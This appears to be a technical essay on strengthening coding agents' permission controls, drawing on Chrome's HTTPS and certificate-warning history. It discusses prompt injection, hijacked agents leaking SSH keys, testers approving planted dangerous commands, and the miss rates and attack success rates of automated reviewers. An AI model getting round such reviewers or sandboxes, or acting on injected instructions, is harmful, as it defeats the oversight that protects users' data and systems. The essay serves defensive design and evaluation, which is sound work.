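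Chrome remembers which HTTP sites a user has approved, so it never warns again about the ones they visit most often, even though an attacker can still tamper with those sites on any visit. Google seems to have accepted this risk because a user who has already said yes ten times is unlikely to learn anything from an eleventh warning.

### How many warnings people see

In the experiment, the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three warnings a week. Warnings were even rarer at launch. In *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, Pogorelec (2026) quotes early Google data showing that nearly 95% of desktop users saw no warnings in a given week and less than 1% saw three or more. Rates on mobile were lower than on desktop. Google had expected warnings to fall as more sites moved to HTTPS, which may explain the drop, but the two sets of figures may also cover different mixes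 of users.

Out of every 100 million desktop users, more than five million would see at least one warning in a week. How many users ever see one depends on whether the same people see warnings each week. If the same 5% did, the other 95% would never see one, but if each week's 5% were drawn at random, about 93% of users would see at least one within a year. This matters for opt-outs because a single badly timed warning can lead someone to turn warnings off in settings, and they may never turn them back on.

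Averages can also hide groups of users who are much worse off. In early 2017, Felt and colleagues found that 63% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS in the United States, but only 36% did in Japan and 29% in South Korea. They advised browser makers to split the figures by country and operating system before changing a warning. Google published the 2025 shares by operating system but no warning volumes by country, so outsiders can't tell whether users in some countries still see many more warnings than users elsewhere.

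The choice of unit can change how much browsing appears to use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both search for cats and visit the same nine HTTP sites in the same order. Alice opens each result in a new tab, so one of her ten page loads, the search page, uses HTTPS. Bob uses the back button and reloads the search page each time, so about half of his page loads use HTTPS. Felt and colleagues advise counting what the user will experience, which means page loads for a warning that appears once per page and time spent for a label that stays on the screen. Google eventually reported warnings per user per week, which fits that advice well.

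### What Google has not published

Google has not published how many people turned the setting off or how many continue to the site when they see the warning, so outsiders cannot calculate the opt-out share b or the adherence rate (the share of warnings after which the user does not proceed).

The opt-out rate matters less here than it would for an agent. A Chrome user who turns off "Always Use Secure Connections" loses these warnings and returns roughly to the previous year's default. The old label stopped nothing before the browser connected, so it caught almost no attacks that tampered with traffic. The new default would therefore catch more of these attacks than the old one at almost any opt-out rate. Turning the setting off also takes longer than pasting a bypass flag into a script. *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) traces the route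 through three levels of menus.

The missing click-through figure is a bigger gap. Most people who click through are visiting a harmless old site that nobody is attacking, so a high rate would not by itself mean that the warning had failed. But the warning can look the same when an attacker blocks the HTTPS version of a site that has one. How much the warning protects users depends on whether they stop in that situation, which Google's counts of warnings don't measure. Researchers have studied the related warnings about faulty certificates and found that people's reactions depend heavily on the warning's design.

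Google has not estimated how many attacks the change prevented. Thompson and colleagues say the danger is real, since tools for hijacking page loads are easy to get and attackers have used HTTP to compromise devices in a targeted attack, but they give no count of attacks before or after the change. Such attacks would be hard to count because successful ones may leave no trace that the victim or the browser could report. The growth of HTTPS is still good evidence of protection against eavesdroppers, who can't read the contents of an encrypted page. Any protection against attackers who tamper with pages has to be inferred, because the published record shows only that Google put a warning in front of a huge number of users with very little friction.

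### How far the comparison holds for agents

A website owner can remove Chrome's warning for every visitor by installing a certificate once and setting it to renew automatically. Google could therefore expect the number of warnings to keep falling without any further effort from users.

An agent's actions vary from run to run. The dependency updater might install a package with a single routine command one night, then hit a version conflict the next night and write and run a short script to resolve it. The owner's approval of the command wouldn't cover the script, and approving every possible script in advance would mean approving almost anything. A rule about commands may therefore keep causing new interruptions for years.

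The comparison with HTTPS works better for rules about fixed resources than for rules about dangerous commands. The updater needs the same package registry every night, whatever commands it writes, so its owner can add that one address to the network settings and rarely think about it again. A vendor that wants to turn network access off by default could follow Google's order fairly closely. It would make the address easy to add, show owners which connections would fail, and block those connections only when few are left. But nothing like a certificate exists to prove that a command is safe. Chrome can find out whether a site answers over HTTPS by trying it, while a person or a program has to judge whether `rm -rf build` is a sensible clean-up or a mistake.

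Copying the private-address exemption directly would be risky. Local addresses are safer than public ones for a browser because fewer attackers can get at the traffic. But the local network may be the most dangerous place an agent can reach after reading a malicious instruction, because it holds internal databases, and a cloud machine's credentials are available at a local address. A vendor can use Google's two tests for an exemption, that the people affected can't reasonably comply and that the remaining risk is lower, but it has to apply them to its own threats.

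Chrome's handling of automated tests is a closer parallel to headless agent runs. Companies test their websites with scripts that drive Chrome, and a warning can stall a test when no one is there to click it. Chromium's guide recommends a launch flag, `--unsafely-treat-insecure-origin-as-secure`, which takes a list of the sites the test needs and leaves the warning on for all others. Before the full launch, testers could also turn off the whole feature with another flag, but that flag affected nothing else. The bypass flags in today's coding agents are much broader. If a nightly job fails on one blocked download, its owner needs a way to allow just that download, and it should be as easy to find and paste as the flag that turns everything off.

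## Testing what will break before the change ships

Before a vendor tightens a default, it needs to know which user tasks the change will break. It can start by listing the ways people use the agent, then replay recorded sessions against the new rule. After that, it can run the rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked without blocking anything. The vendor then sorts these records by cause, fixes the most common causes or contacts the affected users, and repeats the tests until it can accept the remaining breakage.

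### Listing the kinds of use

A check that one user can clear with a keystroke can stop another user's scheduled job. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added a check to Claude Code that asked the user before a web or shell call sent the account's email address over the network. Six days later it narrowed the check, and according to the changelog, scheduled runs "no longer stop at its prompt". The narrower version refuses, without asking, only shell commands that contain the address and set a User-Agent, the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. The changelog doesn't give the number of runs affected, but testing a single scheduled job that sent the address would have exposed the problem.

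| Kind of use | Who can answer a prompt | What the test should include |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive session | The developer | Each operating system and editor |
| Scheduled job | Nobody until the owner next looks | Weekly and month-end jobs as well as nightly ones |
| Build pipeline | Nobody, though a failed build is visible to the team | A fresh machine with no remembered approvals |
| Product built on the API | The product's own users, if its developer built a way to ask them | The developer's approval code and time limits |

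The vendor can fill in much of this list from usage data. If customers send no data, the vendor has to ask them what they run or give their administrators a way to test the rule themselves.

### Replaying recorded sessions

In a replay, the vendor takes each recorded action, reconstructs the input the rule would have received at that moment, and applies the rule to it. The replay doesn't execute the actions, so the test is safe and fairly inexpensive. Replaying the same sessions under the old rule shows which blocks are new.

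Anthropic tested automated review this way on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work. But a customer with an unusual package registry or a custom deployment script could hit blocks that never appear in employees' sessions.

Some rules need information that the recording lacks. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), one rule depended on which user was cancelling a ticket, but the agent's call didn't include the user's ID. The researchers paused the agent and had it make the call again with the ID. They checked the new call against the rule, then let the agent continue with its original call so the test didn't change what it did next. If the agent couldn't supply the missing detail, they counted the action as unsafe.

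Recordings also go out of date, because a newer model may write different commands for the same task. A vendor that plans to release a new model and a new rule at the same time should test them together.

### Log-only mode

For years, websites have been able to test a security policy in log-only mode before enforcing it. A site's Content Security Policy tells browsers where its pages may load scripts, images and other resources from. This helps stop an attacker's script from running, but a strict policy may also block a payment form that the site's owners forgot to allow. They can therefore send the policy first under a separate header, `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`. According to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, the browser then reports violations without enforcing the policy, so the owners can fix them before switching enforcement on. The header does nothing unless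 the site specifies where to send the reports.

A site can enforce its current policy while testing a stricter one. CentralCSP, which sells tools for these policies, warns in its guide *Report-Only* against sending only the report-only header, because the browser would report an attacker's script but still run it. An agent vendor should likewise keep enforcing the old default while it tests the new one.

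*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for agents in production, uses log-only mode as one step in a longer process. A new policy must first meet set thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and speed in offline tests, then pass a review. Next it runs in log-only mode on a sample of live traffic, so users aren't affected. If it does well, it starts blocking actions on a limited scale before fully replacing the old policy, which stays in place if the new one fails. Any changes during the trial go into a copy that has to pass the same tests, so the vendor doesn't release an untested version. If a rule depends on a reviewing model, it makes sense to treat a new version of that model as a new rule.

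### What log-only mode misses

A log-only trial can't show what an agent will try instead when a rule actually blocks it. Suppose a new network rule would stop the nightly updater's download. The log records one would-be block, followed by an install, a test run and a finished pull request. With the rule on, the download fails, and the agent might find a cached copy of the package and finish anyway, so the log would have overstated the damage. Or it might try one mirror site after another and run into a dozen more blocks that the log never showed.

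When Claude Code's automated review blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says that after a mistaken block, the agent usually has to retry once. A vendor can check this only by blocking real actions and watching whether the agent still finishes the job.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a guardrail model called PolicyGuard-4B both offline and with a simulated web agent. On 12,000 offline examples, the model made 1,091 errors, or about 9%. In the simulation, the agent had to retry whenever the guardrail blocked an action. The guardrail blocked 72% of the proposed actions that broke the policy, but the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match five and eight tasks out of 49, so the sample may have been small.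 Even so, a vendor would not have guessed from the offline score alone that about five tasks in six would still fail.

The last test before launch needs to actually block agents' actions. The vendor could enforce the rule on copies of customers' jobs in disposable environments, or switch it on for a few customers who have agreed to it. Either way, it could count finished jobs as well as blocked actions.

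### When nobody can answer

Headless runs break worst because nobody is there to correct a mistaken block. A developer at a terminal can approve the action and carry on within seconds, while the owner of a 2 a.m. job finds out in the morning, or later if nobody checks the output.

In the March 2026 design of Claude Code's automated review, the agent stopped and asked the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A headless run ended at the same limits. Anthropic has since changed headless runs to continue without the blocked action when they reach either limit, though they may still stop if the reviewing server repeatedly fails to return any verdict.

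A vendor could make a headless run fail at the first block, skip the blocked step or queue it for a person. Failing at once is easy to notice and prevents later steps from building on a missing one. But a single mistaken block throws away the whole run, and longer runs are more likely to hit one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for letting the agent continue after a block.

An agent that skips a blocked call can still finish the rest of its work. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, intended for build pipelines and other restricted environments, refuses any call that would normally prompt the user. In November, Anthropic added the `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting` setting, which does the same in terminal sessions and lets the agent continue. But a run that skips steps can look successful when it isn't. If the updater can't run the tests but still opens a pull request, a reviewer might assume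 that they passed. The run should list any skipped steps at the top of its output, and report failure to the scheduler if any of them was essential.

Queueing actions for approval keeps a person in charge without making anyone stay up. In April, The Claude Code Digest (2026), an outside newsletter on documentation changes, described a "defer" decision that lets a developer's own code pause an action, show it to a person and resume after approval. At that time it worked only in the TypeScript version of Anthropic's developer kit. Someone still needs to watch the queue. A database migration that was safe at 2 a.m. may conflict with a colleague's change by 9 a.m., so the system should check the action again before running it.

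The nightly updater could use all three. It should fail at once if it can't download packages, because nothing else it does would be useful without them. It can skip a blocked clean-up of temporary files, and it can leave the merge for a person.

### Sorting the blocks by cause

According to Anthropic's reference for these scripts, Claude Code can run a customer's own script whenever automated review refuses a call, so customers can log every refusal. In most sessions the refusal includes the name of the rule that matched, such as `[Data Exfiltration]`. But different problems can trigger the same rule. A blocked upload to a company's own server may mean that nobody listed the server as trusted, that the company recently renamed it, or that the agent was sending data to the wrong place. Each problem needs a different fix, and in the last case the vendor wants to keep the block.

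Google had the same difficulty with Chrome's certificate warnings, most of which appeared when nobody was attacking. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) analysed 361 million error reports that volunteers' browsers sent in a year. Each report included the site's name, the certificates involved and the time on the user's device. Security experts spent several months diagnosing more than 2,000 reports by hand, then wrote rules to classify the rest automatically.

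To find the cause of each error, the rules compared the report with records from Google's web crawler. If the crawler had recorded the same error on that site in the past 30 days, the rules classified the site as misconfigured. Otherwise, they checked for known problems on the user's device or network, such as a wrong clock or a hotel's Wi-Fi login page.

The rules found a cause for 63% of the reports, split almost evenly between websites and users' devices or networks. The researchers checked 100 of the unexplained reports by hand and traced 51 to devices or networks and 37 to websites. Earlier studies had scanned web servers, so they could not detect problems on the user's side. A vendor that tests a rule only on its own machines will also miss problems that occur only on users' devices or networks.

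With causes identified, Google could fix some of them in Chrome.

| Cause | What Chrome did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong clock on the user's device | Told the user to correct the clock | Users corrected it in 53% of cases, against 3.9% with the general warning |
| Website left out part of its certificate chain | Fetched the missing part on Android | Fell from 36% to 3% of certificate errors on Android |
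| Certificate covered `example.com` but not `www.example.com`, or the reverse | Redirected to the working address | Resolved 1.8% of errors caused by mismatched names |
| Wi-Fi login page | Tested a list of known login pages | Expected to nearly double detection |

Acer and colleagues expected these changes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. The clock comparison may overstate how well the new message worked, because Chrome showed the message only when it detected a wrong clock, and those clocks may have differed from the ones it missed. Because attackers can imitate an innocent mistake, users could not click through the clock message and had to fix the clock to reach the site.

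Other causes required someone else to act. Google traced about 1.5 million warnings a week to a bug in Avast's antivirus software, and Avast quickly fixed it. Government websites made up 65 of the 100 sites with the most reports of server errors. The researchers contacted three national governments, and the United States corrected several dozen sites.

Wi-Fi login pages often stopped a browser from sending its report, so the study probably undercounted these pages. An agent vendor that tests a rule by actually blocking network traffic could lose reports in the same way, so it should send them by a route the rule doesn't block.

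### Whether enforcement broke the web

Certificate Transparency was a stricter requirement than anything in that study, because it could make Chrome reject certificates that had worked the day before. Under this system, certification authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, where domain owners can spot any issued improperly. In *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*, Stark, Sleevi and colleagues (2019) measured what happened as Chrome began to require proof of logging. They combined Chrome's usage data with volunteers' error reports, web-crawler records and 75 threads from Chrome's help forum.

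Chrome had been checking for this proof on connections it didn't yet block, which amounted to a log-only trial. In the last week of January 2018, 63% of HTTPS connections met the policy, so enforcing it on all of them would have blocked more than a third. Google instead began enforcing the rule in late July, and only for certificates issued after 30 April and some groups the rule already covered. By early September the rule covered 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied, so it blocked about 0.2% of all connections.

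The number of sites with these errors in the volunteers' reports still jumped, from 119 in a week around the start of July to 9,649 in a week around the start of September. Stark and colleagues inspected the ten sites with the most errors in each week. In July, eight of the ten had used an option from their certification authority that removed domain names from the public logs. In September, all ten had certificates with no proof of logging, because their authorities hadn't yet added support. A few certification authorities may be able to fix most of the sites at once, while contacting 9,649 site owners could take a vendor months. For an agent, the equivalent might be a popular build template that thousands of customers have copied.

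Chrome also used a list of exemptions to allow more time for a change. In 2015 it began to require proof of logging before it would display a company's verified name beside the web address, but it exempted existing certificates that were already in the logs. At first, the list preserved the name on more than 70% of the connections concerned. A year later it accounted for about 7%, and in 2017 Google removed it.

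The web didn't break, but people who saw errors often responded badly. In September, users clicked through 49% of these errors, compared with 28% of all certificate errors that Chrome let them bypass. In 60% of the forum threads, someone suggested or tried the wrong fix or explanation, and turning off antivirus software was a common attempt. In 19%, users noted that the site worked in another browser. Many of the threads came from a Chrome bug that showed false errors, and forum users aren't typical. But the owner of a broken agent job may also not know which protection caused the failure, and may turn them all off.

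### How many runs are enough

Suppose a vendor tests n independent runs and none of them breaks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, the vendor needs about 3,000 clean runs. If one run breaks, the vendor needs about 4,700 runs in total to reach the same limit.

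The runs have to be independent. If the vendor tests 100 nightly jobs for 30 nights, it has 3,000 runs, but they aren't independent, because a rule that breaks a job will often break it every night. If none fail, the test may show only that the rule breaks no more than about 3% of jobs.

A pooled sample can also hide a rare job that always fails. Suppose one run in 10,000 belongs to a month-end billing job that the new rule always breaks. A random sample of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing that job. If it does, and nothing else fails, the vendor will correctly conclude that the rule breaks fewer than 1 run in 1,000, but the billing job's owner will see it fail every time. Running that job once would have revealed the problem.

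Pooling hides common problems too. Acer and colleagues found that incomplete certificate chains caused 36% of the error reports on Android but only 1.3% on Windows, so a test with mostly Windows users would have made a serious Android problem look minor.

The vendor should therefore run every distinct pipeline it can find at least once, then apply the 3/n rule separately to each kind of use. Four kinds at 3,000 runs each would take 12,000 runs. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports a cost of about $80 to run a benchmark of 50 to 300 tasks. At that rate, the vendor's runs would cost roughly $3,000 to $19,000. Real jobs may take longer and cost more, but finding enough different ones is probably the harder part.

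A vendor that only wants to know whether the change will leave users better protected needs far fewer test jobs. Raising the catch rate from 89% to 95% improves overall protection as long as fewer than 6.3% of protected sessions opt out. If about 50 randomly chosen jobs all run cleanly, the vendor can be fairly confident that the rule breaks no more than 6% of jobs. Even if every affected owner turned the protection off, users overall would be about as well protected as before, provided that the broken jobs were no more frequent or dangerous than the others. But a vendor with a million headless runs a day would then be breaking up to 60,000 of them, and even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,000 broken runs a day.

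## Cutting false alarms before blocking more

A stricter rule may leave users less protected even if testing shows that it breaks almost no jobs. Jobs keep running because users can clear most of the new prompts with one keystroke, but each harmless prompt gives them practice in approving without reading. The next dangerous command will arrive in a prompt that looks the same. A vendor that wants to stop more dangerous actions should therefore first reduce how often its controls interrupt harmless ones.

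### Why people stop noticing warnings

People respond less to something the more often it recurs, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) measured this with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after the second exposure to a security warning and fell further with later exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) link this to a general pattern in which the brain responds less strongly to a stimulus as it repeats. If so, much of the loss of attention is involuntary, and telling users to be more careful probably won't restore it.

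Anderson and colleagues also designed a warning that changes its appearance. In two experiments, one using brain imaging and the other mouse tracking, people habituated to it much less than to ordinary warnings. An agent vendor could vary its prompts too, but people would then spend more effort looking at requests that are nearly all harmless.

That leads to a second problem, the false-alarm effect. People who have learned that a warning is usually wrong stop acting on it, even when they notice it. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. If the agent asks about every action, someone who approves everything without reading makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Now suppose a check blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it blocks about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so roughly one block in six is correct, which is often enough to make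 a block worth reading.

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to an agent that reviews code. It accepted a modestly lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it expected users to bypass a slow or noisy defence.

People who work with agents show signs of both effects. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of the 16 participants in its user study used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%.

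Approval of pull requests written by humans in the same projects fell over the same months, so those reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also approve more and comment less. To separate justified trust from inattention, researchers need to know which requests people should have refused.

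### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic ran such a test before it made automated review the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study measured.

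They refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two stopped a command, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
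| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had also checked everything that automated review allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Asking a person as well would have added hundreds or thousands of prompts across the study and caught another six dangerous commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Automated review's block rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce the testers' decline, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it planted the commands at random points. If it didn't, the testers who had already reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

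About 83% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command before they had seen many prompts in that session, and this early figure may matter more to a vendor than the decline. The testers may have brought the habit from other work, or failed to recognise the danger. Either way, if a vendor cut prompts until everyone was as alert as these testers were at the start, people would still let most dangerous commands through.

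### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic tested its own product shortly before a launch that depended on the result. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and refusing a command could only slow down their paid work.

The 89% is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it planted. If it repeated only 20 across sessions, the result would depend heavily on which 20 it chose. And the figure means little without the rate of false blocks, because the comparison covers only dangerous commands and a reviewer that blocked every action would have scored 100%.

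People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people who don't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about the trip. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

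Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved, while a coding agent shows a command. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts, more than a third of which deserved a refusal. So 13.6% is best taken as a measure of how people handle a long run of technical prompts that are almost all harmless. People can do better when the questions are clearer and there are fewer false alarms.

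Yan's study also gives a reason not to expect too much from cutting prompts. In a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. This removed most of the false alarms, so 70% of the prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% in the group that saw every prompt. But participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the other group. The groups had 44 and 34 people, so the difference may be chance, but the results show no sign that more accurate prompts made people more careful. Some participants may have approved overreaching actions because they were happy with the extra help. More than 80% in each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

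Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions also favours automated review. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with automated review and 6.3% of those with manual approval, and the gap appeared at every severity level tested. But users chose their own modes, which could bias the comparison. The grading could also bias it, because if the grading model tends to miss the same kinds of harm as the reviewing model, it will undercount the harm that automated review let through.

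Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. This difference is more useful for designing a control than for comparing safety. Users may often reject a plan just because they want a better one, but they do push back when they are asked once, in ordinary language, about their own goals. The owner of the nightly updater could sensibly judge a plan to update the declared packages, run the tests and open a pull request without merging it. The owner would learn less from forty separate commands and take longer to read them.

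### Removing prompts with a sandbox

A vendor can avoid many permission prompts by limiting the damage an agent's actions could do. With Claude Code's sandbox on, the agent can read files and write inside the workspace without asking, and network access is off by default. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

The sandbox needs to limit both files and the network, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. When a command tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user gets an immediate notification and can decide whether to allow it.

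An 84% cut turns 100 prompts into 16. If all the dangerous actions were among those 16, each remaining prompt would be about six times as likely to involve one. In the example with one dangerous action in 1,000, the rate would rise to one in 160. Anthropic doesn't report whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, but they would have little reason to, because approving everything would still be right more than 99% of the time.

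OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex. Even with the sandbox on, its internal snapshot contained 720 requests, too many for people to read carefully. Trębacz and colleagues describe many such requests as mundane network calls or simple scripts. Both companies therefore added a model to judge the actions that the boundary alone couldn't settle.

### Automated review in two stages

Claude Code's reviewing model decides in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the agent carries on. Otherwise, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information and either confirms the block or allows the action.

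Anthropic published the error rates for each stage when it introduced the feature in March 2026.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only the actions that the first has flagged. It can release them but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through, so adding it can't reduce misses. Its value depends on how well it distinguishes false alarms from real dangers. The published rates imply that it released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the real dangers. Most actions never reach the second stage, so the vendor doesn't pay for slower reasoning on them.

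In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. Making the model more suspicious in general would stop some of these actions, but it would also block things that users had asked for. Anthropic tried changing the model's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

Giving the reviewer better information can reduce both kinds of error. For example, the command `git reset --hard` returns a project to an earlier saved version and discards any unsaved changes. It is harmless unless there are unsaved changes, in which case it could destroy a day's work. Claude Code now shows the reviewer the state of the project before such a command runs. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted, since sending code to the team's own repository may be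 routine.

Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks testing the reviewer with synthetic attacks. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks in that set that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

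Anthropic did not publish a new rate of false blocks with these results, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.4% still holds. A vendor that improves its reviewer this way should retest it on the harmless actions whenever it retests it on the dangerous ones.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox and caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. A few of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct rejections rather than false blocks, because OpenAI measured against requests that users had approved, and users approve some actions they should refuse. The two companies used different test sets, so we can't tell from these rates whose reviewer is better.

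### What a false block costs

A rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a long session gives it many chances. Over 200 checked actions, the expected number of false blocks is 200 × 0.004, or 0.8. If each action is independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

With the first stage alone, the expected number of false blocks per session would be 200 × 0.085, or 17, and a session without any would be almost impossible.

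If every false block ended the session, more than half of these long sessions would fail even with both stages. But Claude Code lets the agent try another way, so a false block usually leads only to a retry. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer rejected seven of the 720 requests. The agent found an acceptable alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. If three in seven false blocks in the 200-action session also led to a stop, the chance of at least one stop would fall from 55% to about 29%. This is a rough estimate, because seven cases are too few to give a reliable rate and some of those rejections were presumably correct.

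Retries matter even more for a headless run. If the nightly updater makes 40 checked actions, the chance of at least one false block is about 15%, or roughly one night a week. If each of those ended the run, the owner would be back to fixing the job every week and would probably consider using the bypass flag. In practice, false blocks won't be spread so evenly, and one updater may hit the same one every night while another has none.

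False blocks also count towards the 20 blocks after which Claude Code hands an interactive session back to the user. At a false-block rate of 8.5%, false blocks alone would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to approve prompts by hand again. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions.

This gives a rough way to judge whether the second stage is worth its extra misses. On the 52 real cases, the first stage alone would catch about 93% of dangerous actions, against 83% for both stages. Using the first stage alone would protect users better overall only if its additional false blocks led users to turn the review off in fewer than about 11% of protected sessions (the break-even formula is 1 − c₀/c₁). On the synthetic data leaks, where both versions catch more, the limit is about 4%. Nobody has published how often users would turn the review off, but with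 about 17 false blocks in a long session instead of one or none, it could easily be more than that.

A vendor also needs to know which blocks are false, because the number of blocks doesn't show whether the control is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that the review is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with about 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous. Gusto's sessions may have fewer checked actions, in which case more of the blocks were probably correct, but someone would have to review a sample of the blocks to find out.

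### When the user is a careful reviewer

Automated review can make things worse for users who actually read every prompt. Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for them, because it replaces their own judgement with that of a model that sometimes makes mistakes.

A person would have to catch more than 83% of dangerous actions to beat the reviewer on the 52 real cases. An engineer who checks one database migration with a colleague and a recent backup might well manage that, but someone who approves commands all afternoon while doing other work probably won't. Nearly half of respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, but Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that such answers are hard to trust.

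Careful users also supervise agents by interrupting them. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupt the agent more often. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Interrupting works well for code, which users can read and change before anyone uses it, but badly for a deleted database or a leaked password, because the harm may be permanent by the time the user notices. A person's approval is therefore most valuable for the few actions that nobody can undo.

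In the survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred the agent to ask each time, so the vendor can leave manual approval available and let users require a prompt for particular actions, such as deployments. If one of these users switches from automated review to manual approval, the vendor shouldn't count that as a switch to bypass mode, since it may be an improvement for them.

Wang and colleagues object more generally to letting a model decide what the user wants, because users' instructions are often vague and the missing details may exist only in the user's head. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic's misses support the first point, since most came from misjudging what the user had agreed to. But asking the user helps only if they read the question. It makes more sense to let the model settle the routine cases and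 ask the user about the few that depend on what they meant, though Yan's participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions in that arrangement.

### Doubts about relying on a model

The software developer Simon Willison responded to Anthropic's announcement on his blog in August 2026. He agreed that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worried most about prompt injection. In particular, he doubted that any version of the reviewer could protect against a malicious package that looked like a normal part of a project. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

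Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run a prompt injection test. Across 72 scenarios, each run ten times, no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with automated review on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. Almost all the resistance in this test therefore came from the models themselves, and the result provides little evidence of how much the reviewer added.

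In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with automated review, so OpenAI's reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer around the time Anthropic published these results, so the current figures may differ. Trębacz and colleagues had already warned that people testing the reviewer had found ways to mislead it, and that it shouldn't count as a guarantee of security.

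Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that would do harm in the wrong hands. Anthropic agrees that automated review isn't enough by itself, because any defence that relies on a model's judgement will sometimes fail. A fixed limit on files or network access still holds when the model is wrong. It can also cause few false alarms if it fits the work. For example, the nightly updater's network access could be limited to its package registry.

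## Choosing between a warning, a block with an override and a firm block

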